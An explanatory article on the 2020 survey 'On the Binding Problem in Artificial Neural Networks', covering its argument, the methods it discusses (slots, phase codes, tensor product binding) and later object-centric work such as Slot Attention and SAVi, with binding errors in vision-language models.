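# Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber's "On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks"

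## The binding problem before 2020 and the paper's claim about generalization

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) is a survey and position paper by Klaus Greff, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Greff worked at Google Research in Berlin at the time, and van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano. They ran no experiments for the paper. They drew on work from machine learning, neuroscience and psychology to argue that artificial neural networks, the systems of simple connected units that learn from data and underlie most current AI, generalize less well than people do, mainly because they cannot bind.

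Binding here means grouping information that is spread across a network into one unit. The binding problem, in the paper's sense, is the inability of neural networks to form separate entities by grouping information dynamically and flexibly, whatever the input. An entity can be a physical object, but also a spoken word, a category or a goal.

### Two fruits and four features

Greff and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an apple and a pear. Suppose a network describes what is in front of it with four features, in the order red, green, apple, pear. A red apple gives (1,0,1,0) and a green pear gives (0,1,0,1). If both appear at once and their features add up, the result is

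(1,0,1,0) + (0,1,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).

A green apple next to a red pear gives

(0,1,1,0) + (1,0,0,1) = (1,1,1,1).

The network produces the same description for both scenes, so later layers that receive only this description cannot recover which fruit was red. This is the superposition catastrophe. The ambiguity arises only when the objects differ in both colour and kind. A red apple next to a red pear, for example, gives (2,0,1,1), which fits only one pair of fruits.

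One way to avoid the binding problem is to have a unit for each combination of properties, so that "red apple" and "green apple" have different units. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2015) point out in *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* that the number of units then grows exponentially with the number of properties. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions need 30 units if each has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does. Representing properties separately also works better for new objects, since a network shown a circle for the first time can already represent where it is.

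Another solution is to give each object its own set of features. This keeps the objects' features from getting mixed up, but "red" in the first set is unrelated to "red" in the second, so the network can't easily compare the two objects or apply what it learned about one to the other.

### From Rosenblatt to Fodor and Pylyshyn

Frank Rosenblatt, known for the perceptron, an early neural network, described an example of the binding problem in 1961, before the problem had that name. In his example, a system has to report whether a shape is a square or a triangle and whether it is at the top or the bottom. When the system is shown a square and a triangle, one above the other, all four features become active and nothing indicates which shape is on top.

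Christoph von der Malsburg proposed in 1981 that the brain solves the binding problem by timing: neurons that represent features of the same object fire in synchrony with each other but not with neurons that represent other objects. Greff and his co-authors still found this idea promising in 2020, though they acknowledged that it was controversial. Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, report that recent evidence has largely refuted it, because the synchrony is too weak to link neurons more than a few millimetres apart.

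Meanwhile the psychologist Anne Treisman had found that people make binding errors too. Someone who briefly sees a red circle and a blue square may report a blue circle. Treisman called such errors illusory conjunctions, and her feature integration theory explains them by dividing vision into two stages. The first registers colours, shapes and orientations in parallel across the visual field. The second uses attention to join them, one location at a time, and when attention is overloaded the wrong features get joined. The theory also explains why people quickly spot a target with a unique colour but have to search for one that only a combination of features distinguishes.

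Scholte and de Haan interpret the same errors differently. They point out that the errors occur mainly when arbitrary combinations of features are shown briefly, whereas in natural scenes colour, texture and shape go together predictably. They argue that the binding problem may be an artefact of assuming that the brain separates features, and that deep networks avoid it because they never separate them. They concede that such networks cannot keep track of an object through occlusions or gaps in the input. Greff and his co-authors want object representations partly for this purpose, so the disagreement is partly about what to call the problem.

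In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a related point to challenge connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind with neural networks. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Symbolic systems have this property, called systematicity, by construction, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the neural networks of the day lacked it. The problem is close to the fruit example, because both sentences contain the same three words and a code that merely adds the words up is identical for both. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, sort later replies into two kinds. Some critics built specialized networks that were more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, and others argued that people are less systematic than the two had claimed.

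"The binding problem" can also refer to the question of how one unified experience arises from processing scattered across the brain. Greff and colleagues mention this use of the term only in a footnote, and their argument does not depend on it. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* makes the same distinction, classing the perceptual and cognitive binding problems as functional and treating the unity of experience as separate.

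### The authors' earlier work

Greff seems to have started their joint work on binding. Van Steenkiste (2020) writes in the acknowledgements of his dissertation, *Learning Structured Neural Representations for Visual Reasoning Tasks*, that several of their joint ideas would not exist without Greff's "initial curiosity and tenaciousness" about binding in neural networks.

The 2015 paper with Rupesh Srivastava already contains a brief version of the diagnosis and explains why machine learning had given binding so little attention. Popular image datasets mostly showed one object at a time and speech datasets one speaker, so there was rarely anything to confuse. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors at every position of an image, also keep objects separate when the objects are far enough apart.

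The method in that paper treats an object as a group of pixels that help to predict one another. A network first learns to remove noise from images of single objects. Given an image with several objects, the method assigns the pixels to clusters at random, and the network reconstructs the image separately from each cluster's share. The method then shifts each pixel towards the cluster that predicted it best, and repeats the cycle. For example, if a pixel is white, and one cluster gave white a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the first gets 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% of the pixel and the second 25%. The clusters usually settle within five to ten rounds. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect grouping, the method scored above 0.5 on all six test sets and above 0.8 on four.

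Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2017), in *Neural Expectation Maximization*, made the clustering itself trainable. They model an image x as a mixture of K objects, each with its own vector θₖ:

P(x | θ) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ P(xᵢ | θₖ)

Here i runs over pixels, k over objects, and πₖ is the prior share of object k. The same network translates every θₖ into pixel predictions, so the vectors share a format, and each should carry information only about its own object. The procedure alternates between dividing the pixels among the objects, as before, and adjusting each θₖ to fit its share. Every step is differentiable, so the whole procedure can be trained by backpropagation, and the network can learn what counts as an object without labels.

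On small binary images with three shapes, the plain version scored 0.475 on the same scale, and a variant with a recurrent network scored 0.826. On videos of moving shapes, where the network had to predict the next frame, the recurrent variant scored 0.970 with three shapes and 0.878 with five. These are toy images, and two years later the authors called unsupervised approaches in general brittle and not yet scaled to real-world data.

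That remark comes from van Steenkiste, Greff and Schmidhuber (2019), *A Perspective on Objects and Systematic Generalization in Model-Based RL*, a short workshop paper that was the preliminary version of the 2020 survey. It already divides the problem into segregation, representation and composition, which roughly mean finding the entities, keeping them apart and relating them. The workshop paper is about agents that learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and the survey extended the claim to neural networks in general.

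### The argument

Set out as premises, the case in the survey runs like this:

1. Neural networks do not generalize systematically. They fail on new combinations of familiar parts, and they need far more data than people.
2. People generalize well because they understand the world in terms of symbol-like entities, which they can process independently and recombine.
3. To form and use such entities, a network must route information differently depending on the input. In regular networks the architecture and the weights largely determine the routing, and training fixes both.
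4. Regular networks therefore cannot bind, so they do not come to process information symbolically as a by-product of learning. This is the root cause of the failures in premise 1.

The word "regular" matters in the third premise because the survey itself describes self-attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, as a way of adapting the routing to the input. The strength of the claim also varies. In the introduction, binding is the "underlying cause" of the limitation. In the discussion it is the "primary cause", and in the concluding section the limitation is "largely due" to it. The weaker wording is easier to defend because it leaves room for other causes.

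To support the first premise, Greff and colleagues cite failures from several fields, nearly all from the years just before they wrote. In language, networks had trouble systematically applying syntactic rules, such as those for verb tenses and embedded clauses.

Game-playing agents failed after changes that would hardly trouble a person. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues used A3C, then a leading algorithm for learning from reward, to train an agent on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They then moved the paddle up a few pixels, or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and tested the agent without further training. It averaged 0.60 with the shifted paddle and 9.55 with the wall. Their own system, which receives a list of objects and learns rules of cause and effect between them, scored 41.42 and 35.22. They give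 no A3C score for the original game, so the size of the drop is unknown. In another study that the survey cites, *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018), an A3C agent scored over 400 on ordinary Breakout and at most 3 on altered versions.

In vision, Robert Geirhos and colleagues had made images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. People mostly named the shape, while neural networks mostly named the texture. Greff and his co-authors took this as a sign that networks learn surface statistics instead of the underlying concepts.

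### Does binding explain the failures?

The paper's claim that a lack of binding causes these failures of generalization is an inference to the best explanation. The failures are real, and a lack of binding would produce failures of this kind, but so might narrow training data or networks that were too small. The cited experiments do little to separate these possibilities.

The texture result is probably the weakest support. Most pictures in such tests show one object, and the 2015 paper by Greff and colleagues had already pointed out that a single object hardly poses a binding problem. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) also dispute the finding itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the hybrid images spread the texture over the background as well, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them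 towards shape. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of forcing a choice between shape and texture. A standard convolutional network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% when local shape was scrambled, compared with 76% for people. So the network relied on local shape, which still fits the broader complaint that it relies on fragments. But the same architecture, trained with a modern recipe and no added binding mechanism, kept 62% when local shape was scrambled.

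*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks came close to the human preference for shape after a change in how they were trained, which also suggests that at least this failure came from training.

The Breakout result is harder to explain away, although it does not show that binding is the cause either. Kansky and colleagues also gave the A3C agent extra input channels that marked which pixels belonged to bricks, balls, walls and parts of the paddle. It still scored only 11.10 with the shifted paddle and 8.00 with the wall. A defender of the survey can fairly reply that labelled pixels are not yet separate entities inside the network, and that relating entities is part of the binding problem too. But a concept that covers finding, separating and relating entities can explain almost any failure to generalize, which makes the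 diagnosis hard to refute.

Newer agents have the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on altered Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier, yet every type of agent did worse overall than on the originals. The performance of an agent that works with explicit objects fell least, by about 20%, as one would expect from the survey. But IMPALA, an agent with a larger conventional network and no built-in objects, stayed above human level on average.

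The language failures are the hardest to explain by narrow training data. Greff and colleagues cite work in which networks trained on perfectly systematic data still did not generalize systematically. The same body of work showed that new architectures alone did not fix the problem either.

Specific evidence would be an error like Treisman's, in which a network detects all the right features but attaches them to the wrong objects. None of the three failures above has that form. The survey's closest example is that networks had difficulty learning to tell whether two shapes in a picture are the same, a task that at least requires two objects. The third premise has also become less secure, since *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports approximate symbolic structure in a wide range of trained networks.

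### The alternatives in the survey

Greff and colleagues discuss other routes to human-level generalization, including hybrid systems, in which a neural network typically turns raw data into symbols and a conventional program reasons with them. They accept the aim but prefer to stay within neural networks, because hybrids need more engineering for each task and the fixed interface between the two halves keeps them from adapting to each other. They also point to the brain as evidence that a system can behave like a symbol manipulator without explicit symbols inside it.

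In 2017 Brenden Lake and colleagues offered a longer list of what is missing. Their "core ingredients" of human intelligence included objects, compositionality and model building, but also intuitive psychology, causality and learning to learn. Greff and his co-authors see one shared problem underneath, dynamic binding, and would leave as much of the rest as possible to learning, though they don't reject built-in knowledge of, say, physics or other minds. The main question is how much a network could learn for itself once it could bind, and in 2020 nobody had a network that could be used to test this.

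The last alternative is scale. Large language models had just shown that they could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and the survey acknowledges this as evidence that existing methods might reach human-level generalization with "orders of magnitude more data and network parameters". That is a considerable concession in a paper that blames a missing mechanism. (By 2025 Lake was among the authors, with Griffiths, who judged the gap in compositionality between networks and people "smaller than ever before".)

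Greff and his co-authors limited this concession to language, and wrote that they "remain pessimistic" about similar results in less structured domains, such as learning from raw perceptual data. The distinction fits their argument, because text reaches a network already cut into words or pieces of words, while an image arrives as a grid of pixels with nothing to mark where one object ends and the next begins. But the reason they give is stronger than pessimism, since they say the lack of a binding mechanism "precludes" the emergence of the building blocks that a compositional understanding needs. If that is right, a network without such a mechanism should still fail to form separate objects from images or video, however large it is and however much it has seen.

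## The three parts: segregation, representation and composition

Testing that prediction requires a definition of an object. Greff and colleagues define objects by their usefulness, as self-contained pieces of information that a network can reuse in other contexts. Finding such objects (segregation), keeping them apart (representation) and relating them (composition) place different demands on a network.

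### Segregation

The main example is a picture of three balloons in front of a forest. If something covers part of a balloon, a viewer can guess the hidden part from the visible part. If something covers a whole balloon, the viewer cannot infer it from the rest of the scene and would guess that more forest is hidden there. The parts of a balloon therefore predict one another, but the balloon is largely independent of its surroundings, and its boundary lies where the predictability ends. This also makes the balloon reusable, because what a network learns about balloons still applies when they are in front of a wall, whereas a chunk made of one balloon and the trees behind it would be useless in any other scene.

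Greff and his co-authors had already used this criterion to cluster pixels, and the survey extends it beyond vision. In a crowded room, for example, the objects are the voices, and by touch, someone writing can tell the feel of the pen from that of the paper.

However, the criterion allows more than one division of a scene. Small chunks are easier to reuse, while larger ones capture more structure, with many reasonable compromises in between. The divisions are usually nested, as when a house consists of walls and a roof, and a wall contains windows. Occasionally they conflict, as when a page of text is divided into lines or into sentences, because a sentence can start or end in the middle of a line.

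The best division depends on the task. Someone moving a stack of chairs to another room should treat the stack as one object. Someone counting the chairs needs each chair separately, and someone repairing one may need its legs and screws. A network can't represent every possible object at once because there are too many. A page of text has over 3,000 letters, as well as words and lines. People looking at an ambiguous picture see one interpretation at a time and can switch between them. Greff and colleagues likewise want networks to settle on one stable division but switch to another in response to feedback from the task.

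Segregation also requires keeping track of which object is which over time. In the game of cups and balls, one of three identical cups hides a ball, and as the cups move around, only their history distinguishes them.

By 2020, networks trained on images with hand-drawn outlines could separate the objects in photographs well. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber object to relying on such labels because there are too many useful objects to label, and which objects are useful depends on the context and the task. Predictability is already in the data, so a network could use it to learn a general notion of an object without labels, then refine that notion for particular tasks. This is a good argument against labelling everything, but it doesn't show that a network trained on many labelled objects would fail on unfamiliar ones.

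The methods that the survey covers fall into four families, and each gives something up:

- Clustering methods group similar pixels, but they capture little about objects as wholes.
- Networks that output the outlines directly can learn what whole objects look like. They have difficulty offering more than one division of an image, and the best ones depended on labels.
- Attention methods pick out one region at a time, often through a rectangular window, which suits partly hidden or oddly shaped objects badly.
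- Generative models, such as Neural Expectation Maximization, treat an image as a combination of objects and work backwards to find them. They need either a lot of built-in knowledge about the scene or a learned model, and the learned models still struggled with complex real images.

### Representation

Once a network has formed objects, its representations of them must meet three requirements. The first is separation. An object's features must appear and disappear together, without interfering with those of other objects. The grouping must also be independent of the content, or the network could not represent a combination it had never seen. The second is a common format, in which the same features describe every object. This lets a network compare objects and apply a skill such as grasping to new ones. The third is disentanglement, in which properties that vary independently, such as colour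 and shape, have separate features.

The four-feature fruit code from the previous section is disentangled and has a common format, but it lacks separation. Giving each fruit its own unrelated set of features provides separation but loses the common format. It is hard to get all three properties at once, but the network doesn't need to do so for many objects, since human working memory is thought to hold only about three to nine.

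**Slots.** The simplest solution is to give each object its own container, called a slot, and to process all slots with the same weights so that "red" is represented the same way in each. The survey distinguishes four kinds of slot, which differ in how objects are assigned to them.

| Kind of slot | What determines an object's slot | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Nothing built in, since all slots are interchangeable | The network has to keep the slots from all taking the same object |
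| Sequential | The step at which the network attends to the object | Later stages cannot access all objects at once without an extra mechanism |
| Spatial | The object's position | An object that moves may change slots |
| Category | The kind of object | Two objects of the same kind do not fit |

Spatial slots are the most familiar kind. An ordinary convolutional network already has them, because it computes the same features at every position. They work best when objects are far apart and about the size of the area a slot covers. Sequential slots let the network use as many steps as there are objects.

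Instance slots are the most general, but something has to break the symmetry between them. The 2017 method of Greff and colleagues does this with a random starting assignment, so the slot that represents a given shape can change from one run to the next. The content of each slot also depends on what the others contain, which makes segregation harder.

**Timing and phase.** A network can also keep a single set of features and mark each active feature with the object it belongs to. Von der Malsburg proposed using timing as the mark, so that features of the same object fire together. Networks of spiking neurons can implement this directly, but standard backpropagation can't train them, and running them requires simulating each neuron over time even when the input is a still image.

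Complex numbers offer a shortcut. Each unit's output is an arrow whose length gives the strength of the feature and whose angle, the phase, gives its group. Reichert and Serre (2013), in *Neuronal Synchrony in Complex-Valued Deep Networks*, calculate the strength of a unit's output as

r = f(½|ζ| + ½χ)

Here ζ is the weighted sum of the incoming arrows, χ is the weighted sum of their lengths alone, and f is the unit's activation function. Suppose a unit receives a total input of 3 from one group of neurons, and a second neuron outside the group adds an input of 1. If the second neuron has the same phase as the group, the value in the brackets is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. If it has the opposite phase, the arrows partly cancel and the value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, the same as without the second neuron. The weights are the same in both cases, so only the phase determines whether the signal gets through.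 Regular networks lack this kind of input-dependent routing, according to the survey.

Reichert and Serre trained ordinary networks and then converted them to use complex numbers. In simple experiments, initially random phases settled into meaningful groups, though Reichert and Serre warned that the conversion was not guaranteed to work.

In a phase code, all objects share the same features, so their representations automatically have a common format. But if two objects are red, the one unit for red needs two phases at once. Greff and colleagues add that phase codes differ so much from standard networks that they are hard to combine with the best existing systems. In *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2023), Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, put more weight on the drawbacks of slots. The designer fixes the number of slots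 in advance and gives them all the same capacity. A phase code could in principle adjust both, although the best phase code before theirs had held at most three objects.

### A tensor product, worked through

The third approach comes from Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Each object gets a second vector, called its role. The network multiplies every feature of the object by every number in its role to get a matrix (the outer product), then adds up the matrices of all the objects.

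For example, the red apple, (1,0,1,0), could have the role (0.6, 0.8), and the green pear, (0,1,0,1), the role (0.8, −0.6). The apple's matrix then has (0.6, 0.8) in both the "red" and "apple" rows, and the pear's has (0.8, −0.6) in both the "green" and "pear" rows. All other entries are zero. The first column of numbers below shows the sum of the two matrices, and the second shows the sum when the fruits swap colours.

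| Feature | Red apple and green pear | Green apple and red pear |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8, −0.6 |
| Green | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Apple | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Pear | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 |

Simple addition gave (1,1,1,1) for both scenes, but these two matrices differ. To get the apple back from the first one, multiply each row by the apple's role and add:

- Red: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
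- Green: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0
- Apple: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
- Pear: 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The result is (1,0,1,0), the red apple. The same calculation on the second matrix gives (0,1,1,0), the green apple. The method also works for two red fruits, because the row for "red" becomes (1.4, 0.2), and multiplying it by either role gives 1.

The recovery is this clean because the two roles have length 1 and are at right angles. Smolensky shows that when roles are not at right angles, reading out one object also returns part of the others. If the roles were 60 degrees apart, reading out the apple would return the apple plus half of the pear. The network can still recover each object exactly as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others, but it needs a separately computed vector for each role. When there are more objects than dimensions in the role vectors, exact recovery is generally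 impossible, and the errors grow gradually as objects are added. With random roles, the expected errors become as large as the signal once the number of objects reaches a limit that grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For 100 dimensions, Smolensky's formula, which he calls very conservative, puts this limit at about 13 objects.

Slots are a special case. With the roles (1,0) and (0,1), the first column of the matrix holds the apple's features and the second holds the pear's. More general roles can also carry information about structure, such as a word's place in a sentence. The drawbacks are that n features and m role dimensions require n × m units, and that the network has to do the extra multiplication before it can use any single object.

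### The case for dedicated units

A network might not need slots, phases or roles if it could learn units for combinations of features. The usual objection is that it would need too many units. O'Reilly and Busby answered this in 2002 in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, pointing out that the number grows too large only if each combination needs its own unit. If each unit responds to several combinations, a few units can distinguish many scenes. In their example with three colours and three shapes, one additional unit was enough to resolve every ambiguous pair of objects.

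They also trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid, such as what was at a given location or how the objects were arranged. The network had 200 hidden units, and there were more than 62,400 possible inputs. After training on about a quarter of these, it answered correctly about 95% of the time on familiar objects in new locations. On two objects it had never seen, the error levelled off at about 15%.

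Greff and colleagues reply that features specific to each object lack a common format. They mention O'Reilly and Busby only in a footnote, saying that such proposals do not convincingly meet all the requirements at once. That seems too brief, given that O'Reilly and Busby's network did generalize to new objects. But its inputs only ever contained two objects, built from eight features, and O'Reilly and Busby thought the brain also needed attention to pick out one object at a time.

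The same footnote cites *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014), in which Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. The network learned units dedicated to single letters and words, and more of them when it had to hold more words. Greff and his co-authors take this to show that ordinary networks learn such dedicated units when they lack a binding mechanism.

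A follow-up shows that dedicated units don't always prevent generalization. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks to recall lists of made-up three-part words. A network trained on 30 of the 1,000 possible words failed badly on new ones, while one trained on 300 did very well, and the successful network was the one that had learned dedicated units. What the units are dedicated to probably matters, because a unit for one letter can help represent any new word with that letter, while a unit for a whole word can't.

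### Composition

Separate objects are of little use until the network can relate them. Greff and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of weighing scales. In one, a circle outweighs a square, and in another, a star outweighs the circle. A viewer can conclude that the star will outweigh the square without seeing the two together. "Heavier than" is not a feature of the star or the square, so the network has to represent it separately from both. It also has to represent how the relation behaves. "Heavier than" is transitive and holds in only one direction, while "the same as" holds in both.

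People also derive relations like this in less obvious cases. In 1971 the psychologist Murray Sidman studied a boy who could match spoken words to pictures but could not read. After learning to match spoken words to written ones, he could also match the written words to the pictures and read them aloud, though nobody had taught him to do either.

Variable binding connects particular objects to a relation. To represent "Mary loves John", the network has to put Mary in the relation's first place and John in its second. It should be able to reuse its representations of Mary and John for "John is taller than Mary". There are far too many such combinations to store, so the network has to build them as needed. In "Bob knows that Mary loves John", the combination "Mary loves John" has to serve as an object in a larger one.

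The survey compares two kinds of network for composition. One is the graph neural network, in which the objects are the nodes of a graph and the relations are its edges. The network repeatedly sends messages along the edges and updates each object with the messages it receives. The same small network computes the messages for every connected pair, so what it learns about one pair applies to the others. On many tasks, from predicting how objects move to answering questions about images, graph neural networks had generalized more systematically than standard ones. But someone usually has to supply the graph or else connect every object to every other, and connecting them all loses the benefit of having the right structure. Passing messages between neighbours is also poorly suited to operations that depend on the whole structure at once, such as rewriting a·(b+c) as a·b + a·c.

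A neural computer instead has a recurrent network that reads from and writes to a separate memory. The memory stores the structure as data, so the structure is easier to change. One such system, the Differentiable Neural Computer, received a graph as a list of connections and learned to find shortest paths through it. Given a family tree, it could work out how distant relatives were related. But because a neural computer can learn almost any procedure, little steers it towards reasoning about relations, and it often needs more specialized parts to learn to do so reliably.

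Both approaches start from objects that something else has already formed, and the sentence "The old man the boat" shows why that is a problem. Most readers first group "the old man" as one unit and expect a verb, but the next words are "the boat". The sentence makes sense only if "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. Readers notice the problem during composition, when the parts don't fit together, but it began in segregation, which grouped the wrong words. A system that segregates first and never revises the result could not correct this mistake.

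### What self-attention lacked

Self-attention appears in two places in this scheme. Greff and colleagues list it under instance slots because a network that uses it keeps a vector for each element of its input, such as a word, and processes all the vectors with the same parameters. They also call it "a kind of soft variable binding", because each vector receives a weighted sum of messages from the others, and the network calculates those weights from the current input. They had reservations because the network has to compute every message, even if most have little effect on the result, and because in the common version each message depends only on its sender, which makes it harder to represent several relations. Running several attention operations side by side, as language models do, helps with the second problem.

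Yet they are pessimistic about raw perceptual data because of a "fundamental lack of a suitable mechanism" for binding. The best way to reconcile the two statements is to note that self-attention relates elements that are already there. Text supplies such elements. In an image, the elements might be small square patches, but a patch can contain parts of two objects, and one object can cover many patches.

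So the main thing missing was segregation that is learned mostly without labels and can change with the task. Greff and his co-authors also called for a single system in which the three parts can correct each other, as the boat sentence requires. Earlier attempts had relied on separately trained vision modules or on components built for one domain. They were convinced that a general binding mechanism was possible, but said it was less clear how to build one. They also wanted better tests, because the existing ones either used toy images or lacked the labels needed to check what a network had separated.

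This interpretation makes their position consistent only if self-attention cannot learn the grouping itself. The attention weights between patches depend on the image, so patches of the same object could in principle learn to exchange more information with each other than with the rest of the scene. Greff and colleagues do not prove that training would not produce this. Their evidence was mainly that the networks of the time had not learned to represent objects this way.

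## After 2020: networks built around objects, and binding errors in vision-language models

Six months before the survey appeared in December 2020, *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of the most useful ways of forming slots. The method adapts the attention mechanism of language models to divide an image among slots. Greff and colleagues cite this work, which became the basis for much of the later research on object-centric learning, which trains networks, usually without labels, to represent a scene as a set of objects. *QASA* (2026), one of many extensions, describes Slot Attention as a mainstream paradigm.

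### How Slot Attention works

A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each location. The slots are vectors too. They start as random draws from the same distribution, which breaks the symmetry between them. The method then repeats four steps, usually three times:

1. It computes a score for how well each slot matches each location.
2. At each location, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for the location.
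3. Each slot takes an average of the features at all locations, weighted by its shares.
4. A small recurrent network, the same for every slot, uses this average to update the slot.

Suppose there are two slots and three locations, two on a ball and one on the wall behind it. The slots' shares of each location add up to 1, so if the first slot gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the second gets 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The first slot's shares add up to 1.8, so its average gives the ball locations weights of 0.50 and 0.44 and the wall 0.06. After the update, the first slot resembles the ball more closely and gets a larger share of it in the next round. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 across the locations instead, so both slots can put most of their weight on the ball.

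To train the network without labels, Locatello and his co-authors had it redraw the image from the slots. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask that marks where the picture should appear. Combined, the masked pictures have to match the original image. On computer-generated scenes with up to six simple solids, the grouping scored 0.988, where 1 is perfect. When they replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network that filled the same number of slots, the score fell to 0.604. The network therefore needed a good way of assigning objects to slots, not just separate slots, as Greff and his co-authors would later argue in the survey. But IODINE, a slower method that Greff and others published in 2019, had already reached 0.988 on the same scenes.

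### From synthetic scenes to video and photographs

*Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021), by Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues, with Greff as last author, extended Slot Attention to video. Its network, SAVi, carries the slots from one frame to the next and lets them exchange information in between to predict how the objects will move. This gives each object a lasting identity, a need the survey had illustrated with its example of cups and balls. On simple synthetic videos, SAVi scored 0.928. Slot Attention scored 0.073 when applied to each frame separately, because the measure requires each object to stay in the same slot throughout.

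More realistic videos, with scanned everyday objects in front of photographic backgrounds, required two changes. Kipf and his co-authors trained SAVi to predict optical flow (the movement of each pixel) instead of the image itself, and gave it a hint in the first frame, such as the centre of each object. With both changes, it scored 0.783. Users could also use the hints to select a particular object or part of one, so the division of the scene could depend on the task.

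The survey probably influenced SAVi more than it influenced most later methods. Kipf and colleagues cite it for the benefits they expect from object representations, including better generalization and less need for data, and they share its view that what counts as an object depends on the task. Greff helped build the generator that produced the realistic videos, which supplies the exact labels for testing that the survey had found lacking. Greff and van Steenkiste also co-wrote *SAVi++* (2022), which moved to real-world video. It did so by predicting depth, according to *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026).

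Single photographs contain neither motion nor depth measurements. Seitzer and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, found that plain Slot Attention divided such photographs into patterns unrelated to the objects, and that a larger model did not solve the problem. They suspected that training a network to reconstruct pixels mostly rewards accurate colours. Their method, DINOSAUR, therefore reconstructs the features of DINO, a vision transformer that others had trained without labels. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through attention. DINOSAUR was the first unsupervised object-centric model to work on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs that often show dozens of objects.

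This success fits poorly with the survey's diagnosis, because DINO has no slots. On realistic synthetic images, simply clustering DINO's features separated objects better than Slot Attention did, so DINO had already learned some of the grouping through ordinary training. Seitzer and his co-authors cite the survey for the compositional nature of scenes, but they took the components of their method from other work. Some other papers cite the survey mainly for vocabulary. For example, *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) cites it for the term "slots".

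### Phase codes and the authors' later views

While Greff and van Steenkiste worked on slots for video, Schmidhuber co-authored papers on phase codes. These papers built on *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery* (2022), by Sindy Löwe and colleagues. Reichert and Serre had converted networks to use phases after training, but Löwe and her colleagues trained theirs with phases from the start.

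The network receives each pixel as a set of arrows. Their lengths give the colours, and their directions, or phases, all start at zero. The network compresses the image and reconstructs it, and its learned parameters can rotate the arrows along the way. If parts of the image predict one another but their arrows point in opposite directions, the arrows cancel and the reconstruction gets worse. Training therefore favours similar phases within an object, and a standard clustering method can then group the pixels by phase.

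This worked on simple greyscale images, but on colour images of simple solids the network scored 0.04, close to chance. Stanić and colleagues changed the decoder and added a second training objective. For a random location in the image, this objective pulls its phase towards the phases of locations with similar features and pushes it away from those of locations with very different features. The score rose to 0.54 on images of 96 by 96 pixels with at most six objects, while Slot Attention reached 0.99. They still consider phase codes promising, partly because training them takes about a hundredth of the computation.

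Phase codes also tended to merge objects of similar colour. *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery* (Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2024) reports that its network avoids this error. The network uses complex numbers for the weights as well and processes the image repeatedly.

Greff repeated the survey's diagnosis in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Object Perception in Neural Networks* (2022), which Schmidhuber supervised, but softened one claim. The survey had suggested that networks "do not learn a compositional knowledge representation", while the thesis suggests that what they learn is "not compositional in the same way that human knowledge is". The new wording allows for some compositional structure in ordinary networks.

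### Binding errors in vision-language models

Other researchers used the binding problem to explain the mistakes of models not designed around objects. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested several image generators and four models that take images and text and answer in text: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. They cite the survey as one source among several, but draw their explanation mainly from cognitive science.

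They borrowed their first test from Treisman. When the target was the only green shape among red ones, the four models found it every time, with up to 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. Adding objects was therefore not enough to cause errors.

The models also counted well up to about five objects and much worse beyond that. They did better when all the objects had different colours and shapes, which Campbell and his co-authors attribute to less interference between the objects. Swapping colours or shapes between identical objects changes nothing, so only their positions could get mixed up. This explanation therefore uses a broader idea of binding than the fruit example does.

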